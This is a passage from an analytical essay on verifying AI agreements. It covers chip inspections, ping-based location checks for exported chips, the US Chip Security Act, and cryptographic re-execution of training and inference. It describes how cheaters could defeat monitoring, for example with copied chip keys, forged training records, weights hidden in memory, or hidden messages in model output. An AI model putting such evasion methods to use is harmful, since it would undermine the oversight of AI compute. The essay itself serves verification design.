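A state may resist inspection to hide how little capacity it has. Britain resisted inspections of its armed forces in the early 1930s partly because its stocks of war material had run down. Ministers feared that if inspectors exposed the shortage, France would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. A state that had exaggerated its AI capacity might object to a chip count for a similar reason.

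The secrets at risk depend on the kind of access. An inspector who walks the aisles and reads serial numbers learns mostly about capacity. An inspector who can examine logs, code or the contents of the chips' memory could discover the other items on the list much more easily. Some owners may also not be allowed to grant that access, for instance if they have promised customers confidentiality. *How to Catch a GPU* warns that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may block verification before technical limits do.

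The history of nuclear arms control gives some reason for optimism. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), an earlier study by the RAND paper's lead author, points out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Under New START, inspectors counted the warheads on a missile while a soft cover hid their design. With precautions like this, or the managed access allowed in chemical inspections, governments will sometimes let a rival's inspectors get very close to what they want to keep secret.

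A cover would work just as well over a rack of chips if the rule limited only the number of chips, but not if inspectors had to check the computation. Baker's optimism therefore depends on engineers first developing secure ways to check AI hardware without exposing private data.

### What an inspector could not see

Even an inspector with full access to a data centre would have trouble telling whether a computation was permitted. Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, and weapons generally need much higher enrichment than power stations do. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) observes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that an AI data centre offers no such physical trace. Permitted and forbidden training runs use the same chips, perform the same kinds of arithmetic and turn electricity into heat.

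A chip count can still rule out sites that are too small for a large training run. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP for such runs. A site with 1,000 H100s running at 40% of full speed would need about eight years to reach that threshold, so inspectors could dismiss it unless it was sharing the work with other sites. At the same speed, a site with 100,000 H100s would need 29 days. An inspector who counted those chips once a year would see the same racks whether or not the owner had spent a month on a forbidden run, and by then the finished model could have been moved elsewhere.

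In Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, three of the ten proposed methods involve visits.

| Place visited | What inspectors would check | What the visit could establish | How a cheat might respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre | Chip identifiers and models, total computing speed, signs of tampering, activity logs, training records | Whether the chips match the declaration and, if the logs are reliable, whether they ran permitted work | Hide hardware or doctor the logs |
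| Chip factory | Floor area, chipmaking machines, samples from the production line | An upper limit on output, and whether new chips contain any features the agreement requires | Hide production capacity |
| AI developer | Code, safety tests and security, plus interviews with staff | Whether the developer runs authorised code and carries out the required tests | Hide code, or move the work to an organisation not registered as a developer |

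Inspectors could visit periodically, stay permanently or arrive at short notice to investigate a suspicion. A permanent team would be more likely to notice someone tampering with a rack, but it could not tell what the machines were computing by watching them. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that data-centre visits could probably detect unauthorised training only if the chips kept activity logs. Many advanced chips already in use have no built-in way to do this, so an agreement would have to require that they be retrofitted or phased out.

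Inspections and on-chip logs depend on each other. An inspector can check that a chip is present and that nobody has opened its casing, while a log can record what the chip has been doing. Sending more inspectors would not make up for missing or falsified logs. Wasil and colleagues suggest giving inspectors enough access to rule out an unauthorised run but not enough to see the exact tasks. That is the right goal, but limiting what inspectors see is not enough to achieve it.

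### Could better technology remove the conflict?

Coe and Vaynman expect better sensors to make arms control easier, because satellites and other remote systems can reduce the need for visits. They also suggest giving access to a third party that reports only whether a state is complying. The weakness of that arrangement, as the infiltration of the Iraq inspections shows, is that both sides have to trust the third party to report cheating and to keep what it learns from spies.

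Daley thinks that better technology could also work against an agreement. Software that can extract more evidence of cheating from a set of readings may also extract more secrets. A series of simple usage reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. Combined with satellite images, job advertisements and records of hardware purchases, the reports might show when the next model was due. The inspected state also has to consider what a rival could learn from stored data a few years later, using better software.

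This can produce a feedback loop. A state that fears such inferences provides less data, so its rival is less certain that it is complying. Politicians in the rival state who dislike the agreement cite that uncertainty and call for stricter checks. Stricter checks require more access, which makes the first state more afraid of espionage.

In the earlier example, better analysis could shrink the room for agreement. Suppose new software raises detection at full access from 90% to 100%, so that deterrence needs only about 44% access instead of 50%. If the software also raises the value of the secrets a rival could extract through the narrower check from 50 units to 120, the inspected state would accept less than 38% access, and no agreement would be possible. If that value stayed at 50, the same software would make agreement easier. Daley gives no measurements of how quickly either effect is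 growing, so the loop is a plausible danger but has not been shown to be happening.

How much a rival can infer depends partly on how much data it receives. Measuring power every second produces about 31.5 million values a year, while a monthly result of "within the limit" or "over the limit" produces twelve. Those twelve results would reveal far less, but the inspected state would still need some assurance that the monitor was not secretly storing the detailed readings.

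Daley's remedy is "filterability", the principle that a monitoring system should separate the answer about compliance from everything else it might pick up. The inspected state can then check what the system collected, kept and passed on, instead of relying on inspectors to ignore what they see. Designers would have to specify in advance what each channel could reveal. They would test whether information leaks when a rival asks many questions or combines the answers with other data, and they would limit how long anyone could store the results.

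Daley cites recent work on minimal disclosure that measured and reduced such leaks in six bounded verification tasks. Engineers can therefore test whether leaks can be filtered out, but Daley accepts that six tasks do not show filtering would work across a whole monitoring system facing a hostile state. A filter also cannot control what a rival learns from its own spies and satellites.

The most complete filter would be a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) compares this to an employer learning that a worker is fit to work at heights without seeing the confidential data behind the answer. A less ambitious design, from Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), would repeat parts of the declared work on computers that the two sides supply and share the results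 confidentially.

No filter can determine how much remaining doubt a government should accept. During the Cold War, opponents of a ban on nuclear tests stressed that a cheat could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The method was real, but how practical it was depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents of an AI agreement could similarly stress that a cheat might divide a training run among many small sites. Daley proposes testing such evasion methods under assumptions both sides have approved beforehand, with independent teams repeating the tests and publishing how uncertain the results are.

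Daley's scheme also assumes that both governments want advance warning of each other's large training runs. A state that expected a small lead to become permanent would gain little from giving such warning. It would then see almost no value in the agreement and might refuse even a very discreet check.

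## Can a regulator check where chips are without visiting them?

A chip's location is one of the least revealing facts a regulator could ask for, and the United States already wants to know it. Since 2022 it has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers can divert a chip after a lawful sale. Chip designers often don't sell directly to users. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller on the way, and each sale is an opportunity for smuggling, as Jacob Feldgoise of CSET told Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*

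The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, looks for diverted chips using trade records, intelligence, tips and visits to overseas buyers. US authorities have also hidden tracking devices in shipments they considered high-risk, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). Unlike hidden trackers, which suit a few suspicious shipments, ping-based location verification is meant to work for every exported chip, with the owner's knowledge.

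### How a timed reply limits the distance

The method needs a trusted computer in a known place, called a landmark server, and a chip that can prove its identity.

1. The manufacturer stores a secret cryptographic key in the chip and records the matching public key beside the serial number. Anyone with the public key can check the chip's signature, but only the secret key can produce it.
2. The landmark server sends the chip a new random number and starts a timer.
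3. The chip signs the number and sends it back.
4. The server stops the timer when the reply arrives, and checks the signature.

Because the number is random, the owner can't prepare a signed reply in advance. The signature shows that the reply came from that chip and not from another machine closer to the server.

Let *d* be the distance to the chip, *t* the time for the round trip and *v* the speed of the signal. The signal has to cover the distance twice, so 2*d* ≤ *v* × *t*, which gives

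*d* ≤ *v* × *t* / 2.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, or 200 km per millisecond. Each millisecond of round-trip time therefore adds 100 km to the maximum distance.

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives the example of a chip that is meant to be in Malaysia. If the chip answers a server in Singapore in 5 milliseconds, it must be within 500 km of Singapore. It therefore can't be in China, because the nearest Chinese province, Hainan, is nearly 2,000 km away, and a reply from there would take about 20 milliseconds. The regulator learns this without finding out which building the chip is in or what it is computing.

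Several servers can narrow the area further. In this invented example, the chip is 300 km east and 200 km north of server A.

| Server | Position relative to A | Shortest round trip | Chip is at most | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 5 ms | 500 km away | 361 km |
| B | 600 km east | 5 ms | 500 km away | 361 km |
| C | 300 km east, 500 km north | 4 ms | 400 km away | 300 km |

Each reply puts the chip inside a circle around one server, so the chip must be where all three circles overlap. That area is about 360 km wide and 300 km from north to south, whereas the circle around server A alone is 1,000 km across.

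All three limits in the table are larger than the true distances because cables don't run straight, networks get congested and the chip needs time to sign. An owner can add more delay on purpose, but can't make the chip look closer than it is, because no signal travels faster than light. Delay can therefore enlarge the overlap, but the overlap always contains the chip's true position.

This asymmetry suits export controls. A fast reply proves that a chip is near the server, but a chip that replies slowly might be in China or might just have a poor connection. Servers can allow for poor connections by asking repeatedly and keeping only the shortest time. If congestion makes nine out of ten replies too slow, a lawful chip still has a 96% chance of producing at least one fast reply in 30 attempts.

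Near a border, the timing has to be much tighter. Hanoi is roughly 130 km from China, so to show that it was not in China, a chip there would have to answer a server in the city within about 1.3 milliseconds, including the time it takes to sign the reply. A regulator would need servers close to the chips it wanted to check, and in some border areas the method could not show which side of the border a chip was on.

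The figure of 100 km per millisecond also assumes the signal travels through ordinary fibre. Radio signals travel through air about one and a half times as fast, so a cautious regulator would allow 150 km per millisecond. In the Singapore example, that would put the chip within 750 km, which is still far from China.

### What the timing cannot guarantee

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), compared pinging with GPS and with methods that use nearby phone masts or wifi routers. GPS can locate a chip to within 3 to 100 metres and the mast and router methods to within 50 to 500 metres, while pinging is accurate only to within 10 to 1,000 km. But GPS signals may not reach the inside of a data centre, and equipment costing about $200 can fake them. The mast and router methods rely on infrastructure that was never designed to resist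 cheating, and would typically require adding an antenna to the chip. Pinging is therefore more useful to a regulator who only needs to know that a chip is outside China, because it is harder to fake and precise enough for that purpose.

Pinging works only if the chip's secret key stays in the chip. If someone copied the key, another machine near the landmark server could answer in the chip's place, and the timing would reflect that machine's location. The software that handles the key must also be genuine, and the landmark servers need protection against tampering.

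The check is also weaker if the regulator seeks more precision by estimating distance from the time signals usually take between two cities, which is well above the physical minimum. IAPS warns that a private fibre line could avoid the usual congestion and detours, making a distant chip look closer than it is. The limit based on the speed of light would still hold.

IAPS concluded that moderately and highly capable adversaries could still manipulate the method. Combined with a central registry of chips, it would probably make evasion impractical for most non-state cheaters. That is encouraging for a government trying to catch smugglers, but much less so for an agreement between the United States and China, where the party with a motive to extract keys would have a state's laboratories.

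IAPS estimated that a software-only system for checking that chips are outside restricted countries would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The estimate is for a narrow system and predates any proposal for a legal mandate covering all advanced chip exports.

A chip that is switched off or disconnected doesn't respond. A missing response gives investigators a lead, but it may have an innocent explanation, such as a failed chip or a data centre that its owner keeps off the internet for security. The regulator then has to ask the owner, and perhaps send someone to look.

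### Pinging compared with inspection

CSET's report *Tracking AI Chips*, by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, assessed five families of methods for locating exported chips:

- physical inspections
- mail-in inspections
- video inspections
- inventory management tools
- geolocation, which includes GPS, methods based on the networks a chip connects to, and pinging

CSET judged whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pinging met all four criteria. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the others all fell short on security and that some also failed on verifiability or accuracy. A video tour, for example, would have trouble because the owner controls the camera.

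The researchers then compared the two remaining methods in a simulation of more than 10 million scenarios, modelling each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it could be expected to detect. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pinging in any scenario.

The result is one-sided enough to show that the ranking doesn't depend on any one of the values CSET varied. But the 10 million scenarios are built from assumptions rather than observations of smugglers, and running more of them can't test an assumption they all share. For example, a new way of copying keys in bulk could make pinging everywhere at once less useful.

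A method can also find more chips per dollar than another and still miss most of them. To use invented figures, suppose that smugglers have diverted 50,000 chips, and that a $10 million inspection programme would find 40,000 of them, or 4,000 per million dollars. A $2 million pinging programme would match that rate if it found only 8,000, leaving 42,000 undetected. A government that cared more about the missing chips than about the budget might pay for both programmes.

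Regulators have good reason to use both pings and inspections, because a smuggler has to fool them in different ways. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* notes that smugglers can pass an inspection by displaying replica servers that don't work while the real chips are elsewhere. A replica has no genuine key, so it could not answer a ping. But an inspector can examine an offline data centre and question the people who run it. CSET recommends physical inspections as a supplement, especially for following up suspicious results.

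Feldgoise expects location checks to give BIS leads when chips turn up outside their intended locations, and to force smugglers to spend money on evasion. The added cost might deter some smuggling, but Feldgoise considers the amount "unknowable".

### How much smuggling there is

The value of any location check depends on how many chips are being diverted, which nobody knows. US indictments and press investigations have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, but this is only a minimum, and researchers have to estimate how much smuggling has gone unnoticed.

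Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) found evidence of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents diverted or missing by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of the true total was 660,000, roughly a third of China's AI computing power, with a 90% confidence range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. If the true total is within that range, investigators have already found anywhere from less than a fifth to practically all of it.

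Tavenner quotes an estimate that the total was more than 450,000 advanced chips in 2024 and 2025. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Epoch AI's median, because Epoch AI counts in H100-equivalents, and one newer chip can count as several.

*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a study for the research group C4ADS, used Chinese government records, trade data and corporate data to trace restricted Nvidia chips. The likely routes included purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. According to AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Bloomberg reported that more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million went to Russia over six months through an Indian pharmaceutical company. If those chips had been required to respond to a server in India, missing or slow responses could have alerted investigators.

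Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has changed his position on whether AI chips are being smuggled. In May 2025 he said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and pointed out that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tonnes. According to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026), a Fortune commentary by Carlo Caro, he told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it".

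A pinging rule for American exports would not cover chips that Chinese companies design themselves and obtain illicitly from foreign manufacturers. Huawei, for example, allegedly used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from TSMC, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act would require some form of location check for exported AI chips. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025. In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 42 votes to none (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*, 2025).

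On 28 June 2026 Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan filed a version for inclusion in the annual defence bill. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, allows four kinds of "chip security mechanism":

- periodic audits or inventories at the site where the chips are supposed to be
- periodic statements that all chips are accounted for, from an American-owned company that keeps them under continuous control or from another organisation the Commerce Department considers reliable
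- pinging from a trusted landmark server, using secure software in the chip
- any other mechanism that the department decides can show with "significant confidence" that a chip has not been diverted

The second option relies mostly on a company's word. An American cloud company running its own data centre in Malaysia has a lot to lose by lying, so this may be reasonable for low-risk cases. It would be a poor check on a little-known reseller.

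Under the June text of the bill, the Secretary of Commerce chooses the mechanism and can impose different ones on different regions or companies. Supporters have not always made this clear, and Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* presented the bill as leaving the choice to companies. The Secretary could still let companies choose. CSET recommends that BIS initially accept any method that meets all four of its criteria, which for now would mean pinging or a physical inspection.

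Rehman criticises the word "periodic" because an owner who can predict an audit can move incriminating hardware before the auditors arrive. The June text leaves the department free to order random or short-notice audits but does not require them.

The bill's deadlines have grown longer. The original version gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification, according to BillTrack50's summary, while the June 2026 text allows a year. The dates below assume that the President signs the bill on 31 December 2026 and that the final law keeps the June deadlines.

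| Step | Deadline in the June text | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce reports to Congress on possible mechanisms | 210 days after enactment | 29 July 2027 |
| Commerce proposes regulations | 270 days after enactment | 27 September 2027 |
| Final rule takes shape and exported chips must have a mechanism | One year after enactment | 31 December 2027 |
| Commerce completes its first study of stronger mechanisms | Two years after enactment | 31 December 2028 |
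| Commerce may require stronger mechanisms | Two years after completing the study | 31 December 2030 |

The June text doesn't direct the department to require physical changes to a chip for location checks, or any function that could hinder the chip's operation, such as a remote "kill switch". It exempts chips inside the United States. The Secretary could waive the requirements for reasons that include an undue burden on American competitiveness, but would have to give Congress at least 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

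The bill moved quickly in December. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed a group of chip bills on 3 December (*Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, Political Wire, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed. On 8 December a senior House Republican released a defence bill of more than 4,000 pages, which includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, Reuters, 2026). The negotiators may have changed Huizenga's wording. Techkoll reported on 9 December that the defence bill was due before the House Rules Committee that day, with votes in both chambers to follow.

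### Is it feasible, and would buyers accept it?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026. It called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Representative Bill Foster of Illinois, a cosponsor of the bill, gave a different account in November. He told MIT Technology Review, in an interview summarised by Newsroom America, that Nvidia's representatives had privately reacted to the measures in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm the account.

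Foster has an interest in the bill passing and the association has an interest in stopping it, but their statements are easier to reconcile than they seem. Nvidia may well be able to write software that signs a random number and returns it promptly. Transformer reports that, according to Nvidia, its chips can already gather the data such a check needs. But a working demonstration by Nvidia would not show whether the system could withstand determined smugglers across hundreds of thousands of chips and many kinds of network. A trial in which independent experts were paid to defeat the system would be much better evidence.

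Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale, because chips sit inside servers within complicated and often opaque infrastructure. This is a stronger objection to continuous tracking than to pinging. A regulator looking for smuggled chips could ping each one once a day or once a week, without knowing which rack it was in. A million chips pinged once a day would send about 12 replies a second, which a network of servers could easily handle. It would be harder to keep the registry accurate and investigate the chips that failed to respond.

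Critics also fear that chip tracking would become government surveillance. Some compare it to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device with a built-in way for the US government to read messages. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, replies that location checks don't give anyone access to the data a chip processes. It adds that companies would hold the location data and would notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

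The first reply is sound, since a signed random number contains nothing about the customer's work. The second is weaker. Huizenga's June text would let the Commerce Department keep a record of exported chips, including the location and current user of each one, and require companies to supply that information. A central registry would make smuggling easier to detect, but it would also give the US government a map of much of the world's AI computing power, which a rival's spies would want to steal. However, the text would require the department to explain how its rules would work in countries with strict data laws, and to prioritize confidentiality and cybersecurity when it considers stronger mechanisms.

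Foreign buyers might still distrust a chip that reports to an American company, even if it reports very little. They might worry that a later software update would add other functions, and buy from a competitor instead. The waiver for competitiveness suggests that the bill's sponsors took this possibility seriously. But buyers could also benefit. IAPS points out that a reliable way to prove a chip's location could reduce the need for export bans on whole countries. A Malaysian company that can show where its chips are may find it easier to get more of them. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund points to on-site audits as the alternative to pinging for companies with offline data centres.

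### Who is using the chip?

A company in China can rent chips in another country and use them over the internet, so it doesn't need to smuggle them in. If a developer in Shenzhen rents 20,000 chips in Malaysia, every chip will pass the location check, because they are all in Malaysia.

IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* separates three facts that a regulator may want to verify: where a chip is, who has access to it, and what they use it for. Pinging addresses only the first. Tech Policy Press makes the same point with the example of a chip in Singapore, which could be providing ordinary cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The chip would reply to a landmark server in the same way in either case.

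The US licensing rule of November 2026 is meant to close this gap, but it applies only when an exporter knows that its chips will serve companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. Its threshold of about 760 H100s is low enough to cover customers who rent far less than a leading developer needs.

Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) says the controls target Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and questions whether the government has the capacity to enforce them. Enforcement is difficult partly because an exporter has to judge who will use the chips before shipping them, while a data centre can sign up new customers at any time during the years the chips are in service. The chips may also be resold several times before they reach the company that rents them out.

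The defence bill released on 8 December would go further and order the Commerce Department to require licences for remote access itself, according to Chris McGuire, a former White House official quoted by Shepardson and Freifeld. The cloud company would then be the obvious place to check, because it has the contracts, payment records and login data. But a customer's name may not show who owns it. Kondi had to reconstruct the corporate ownership behind a single importer that had handled $4.6 billion worth of chips, and a cloud company would have to do the same kind of work for any customer that used a front company.

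Checking customers is more intrusive than checking locations because it involves business records, while a ping does not. It also establishes only who the customer is. A cloud company that has correctly identified a renter as a Singaporean research firm still doesn't know whether the firm is designing medicines or training a model for someone else.

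## Can a regulator check what chips compute without seeing the work?

A regulator could find out what a customer is running on rented chips by reading the customer's code and data, but those are what the customer most wants to keep secret. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed an alternative that later designs have built on. The chips store fingerprints of the work, and the developer keeps the full record. The verifier repeats small parts of the work to check whether the record matches the fingerprints.

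### Repeating pieces of a training run

During training, each chip holds part of the model's weights in memory. At random moments, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) pauses the chip, copies those weights to the developer's own storage and computes a hash of them. A hash is a short string that a standard formula derives from a file. Changing a single character of the file changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from the hash.

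A hash therefore works as a cryptographic commitment. A verifier who holds it can't read the weights but can detect if the developer later hands over different ones. Because snapshots happen at random times, the developer also can't swap in harmless weights just before one.

The developer has to keep a transcript of the training run as well. It contains the settings, the training data in order, and checkpoints, which are full copies of the weights saved at intervals. The developer sends the verifier only hashes of these files. A check then goes as follows:

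1. The verifier picks some of the developer's chips at random, examines them for tampering and reads the hashes of their snapshots.
2. The developer loads the matching transcript into a "trusted cluster", a small group of computers that both sides trust and that has no outside connection.
3. The cluster confirms that the files match the hashes.
4. The cluster starts from one checkpoint, repeats the training on the recorded data and compares the result with the next checkpoint. It does this for only a few segments, because repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original.
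5. Programs on the cluster check whether the run obeyed the rule, for example by adding up its FLOP, and report only the answer.

In step 4, the segment passes if the distance between the recorded weights *W* and the repeated weights *W′* is below a small tolerance *ε*. The tolerance allows for small differences that arise when hardware repeats the same training.

A match proves that the recorded data and settings lead from one checkpoint to the next. The snapshot ties this record to the chip, since an unrelated training run would practically never arrive at the same millions of numbers. But a match doesn't prove that the record is the true history. A cheat could claim that a snapshot shows the random starting weights of a model that nobody has trained yet. Baker and colleagues describe a subtler trick, in which the "training" code overwrites the weights with answers hidden in the data, which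 would give the same result on every re-run.

Shavit suggests requiring the developer to generate the starting weights from a short seed that the verifier can check. The developer could also commit to the data and settings before training begins, when nobody knows which weights a snapshot will record. Committing to the data in advance doesn't work well when a model generates its own data during training, as in much reinforcement learning. Researchers had already forged records that fooled earlier versions of the method, and Shavit left a provably secure version as an open problem. Two years later, Baker and colleagues still considered it unclear which extra tests would be enough.

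The protocol still requires physical inspections, but it could make them rare. A training run of about 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, spread over a year, would occupy about 4,000 H100s at full speed. If the developer owned 100,000 of them, inspecting about 60 randomly chosen chips a year would give the verifier a 90% chance of catching the run within 30 days of its end. For the same chance of catching a run the size of GPT-3's, at 3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, the verifier would have to inspect about 24,300 chips a year. Both figures assume that the run reaches twice the threshold, because a snapshot from before the run crosses the threshold isn't evidence of a violation. Owners who didn't want inspectors in the building could remove the storage drives from the selected servers and send the servers to a neutral site.

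### Chips, cables and power meters

Baker and colleagues compare three technical ways to collect evidence about a computation: security features in the chip, network taps on the cables, and sensors that measure things like power use.

A chip with secure boot runs only approved system software. That software could sign a certificate for each job, recording which code and data produced which model. It has direct access to the computation, so it could give the most precise evidence of the three. But it could expose everything the developer wants to hide, unless the chip supports Confidential Computing, a feature that lets two parties run an agreed program on encrypted data and see only the result. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted safety tests of this kind with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy technology group.

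It's still unclear how the software would reliably find the model. A dishonest owner could label one part of the chip's memory as the weights while storing the real ones elsewhere, disguised as ordinary data. The owner might also delete an incriminating certificate. To expose this, the chip could keep a protected count of its certificates, or the verifier could compare the chip-hours they cover with the total available. For example, 10,000 chips running for 30 days provide 7.2 million chip-hours, so certificates covering only 6 million would leave 1.2 million for the owner to explain. All of this assumes that the owner can't break the chip's security.

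A network tap copies the data passing along a cable, which may include users' questions, program code or parts of a model. Links between servers carry about 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so a tap has to keep random samples or process the data immediately. The connections between chips inside a server are faster still, and tapping them would require redesigning some of the server's most advanced parts. Analyzing encrypted traffic also requires the keys. Even with a complete copy, nobody yet knows how to show from the traffic alone that a cluster ran the declared program and nothing else.

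Power meters and other sensors reveal much less, but they can help with what Baker and colleagues call compute accounting. If a cluster is secretly doing extra work, its declared jobs will seem too slow, or its chips will draw more power than those jobs need. To detect this, the verifier has to know how fast the declared jobs should run and how much power they should use, and there is no complete method for estimating either.

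Small errors matter in a large cluster. If a verifier can account for 95% of the work on 100,000 H100s, the remaining 5% equals the output of 5,000 chips. At 40% of full speed, those chips could perform about 6.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in a year, or 63% of the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold in the revoked US order. Sensors are therefore more useful when combined with re-execution. Repeating the declared jobs shows that they are real, and the power readings put an upper limit on how much other work the chips could have done.

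### One request through a monitored data centre

Cankaya's 2026 draft describes a system that combines network taps with re-execution and is intended for an agreement between rival states.

1. The request enters a group of AI servers through a cable with a tap on it, and the summary leaves the same way. File transfers and other customers' requests use the cable too, and the tap doesn't distinguish between them.
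2. The tap divides the traffic into small groups of data packets and hashes each group.
3. The hashes leave on an optical fibre that splits in two, so both sides receive the same signal. The prover recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic to make sure that the tap sent nothing else.
4. The prover keeps the contract and the summary in readable form, along with a manifest that matches the hashes to requests.
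5. At some later date, the verifier picks hashes at random and challenges the prover to account for them.
6. The prover loads the original data into a closed environment inside the data centre, with details of how the model ran.
7. The environment contains at least three separate computers: one that the prover trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one that a third party trusts. Each checks the data against the hashes, runs the declared model on the contract again and compares the new summary with the recorded one.
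8. Each computer also checks whether the request was allowed. If they all agree, the environment releases a minimal answer. When nothing is wrong, this can be just the hashes that the verifier asked about.

The verifier never sees the contract, and the prover can't replace it after the tap has sent the hashes. If the prover can't produce data that match a hash, it fails the check. A different summary in step 7 might come from either a false declaration or a technical fault, so Cankaya would have the two sides investigate. They would also investigate if the three computers disagreed, and no answer would leave the environment until they had done so. Even a disagreement can leak information, since a malicious computer could cause one deliberately as a yes-or-no signal. Cankaya therefore suggests agreeing on how many faults are acceptable.

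The system proposed in the draft reveals little about the work, but it is less light-touch about physical access. Cameras, sensors or guards have to watch the building, and inspectors have to examine samples of the optical parts, because a cable that bypassed the tap would defeat the system. The system also suits running chatbots better than training models. A few hundred chips can answer requests as a self-contained group, with one tapped connection to the outside. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange results, so the monitored group might have to include the entire cluster, or else the taps would have to handle the much faster traffic inside it.

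### Why the arithmetic has to repeat exactly

Repeating a run may not give the same output, because computers round numbers and the result of a long sum can depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

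AI chips split long sums into parts, and how they split them can slightly change how the result is rounded. The split depends on the type of chip, the software and the batch size (the number of requests the chip processes together). A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply may then differ.

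If a verifier accepts approximate matches, a cheat can exploit the tolerance. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) lists examples such as hidden messages in the output, undeclared changes to the software, and secret extra work in a batch. Cankaya found that two widely used programs for running models gave repeatable results if the verifier had the right information and the software avoided operations that finish in an unpredictable order. A software emulator could also reproduce the rounding of several Nvidia chips without using the same chips. This was a proof of concept, and the system draft describes a demonstration on a model with only about 4 billion weights.

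According to that draft, the record must include the chip type, the exact weights, the software versions, how the chips shared the work and the batch size at each step. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, so logging it should add little overhead. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) gives a longer list that includes drivers, the order of requests and the contents of temporary storage. It warns that even a complete record is not "an unconditional guarantee" of an exact match.

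Evidence from training is also encouraging. *ReplayAudit* (2026) tested exact repetition during fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). On models with 7 to 14 billion weights, all 2,100 tested steps matched bit for bit, and the repeatable arithmetic made training roughly 9 to 13% slower. But an earlier version of the checking software, which lacked one of the tests, had accepted two forged records. Exact arithmetic means that rounding error can't explain a mismatch, but a regulator would still need to look for forgeries. The models were also much smaller than a frontier model that trains across thousands of chips.

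### What random checks can rule out

Repeating every request would be impractical for any verifier, but a modest number of random checks can usefully limit cheating, even in a very large fleet of chips.

Let *p* be the share of requests that break the rule and *n* the number of random checks. One check finds nothing wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so all *n* come out clean with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To find the largest share that could plausibly go unnoticed, set this probability to 5%:

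(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is approximately −*p*, which gives

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*.

After *n* clean checks, the verifier can say with 95% confidence that the share of requests in violation is below about 3/*n*. That is 1% after 300 checks and 0.1% after 3,000. The limit doesn't depend on the total number of requests, so 3,000 checks support the same percentage for a small company as for the largest cloud provider.

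Cankaya's system draft describes a fleet of 200,000 chips that answers 17 billion requests a day. The operator sets aside 100 chips, or 0.05% of the fleet, to produce zero-knowledge proofs for randomly chosen requests. The calculation assumes the speed of zkLLM, a 2024 proof system that took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 to prove the work of a 13-billion-weight model on 2,048 tokens. Each chip can then produce about 108 proofs a day, and the 100 chips about 10,800, or one for every 1.6 million requests. If every proof is valid, fewer than 0.028% of that day's requests were violations.

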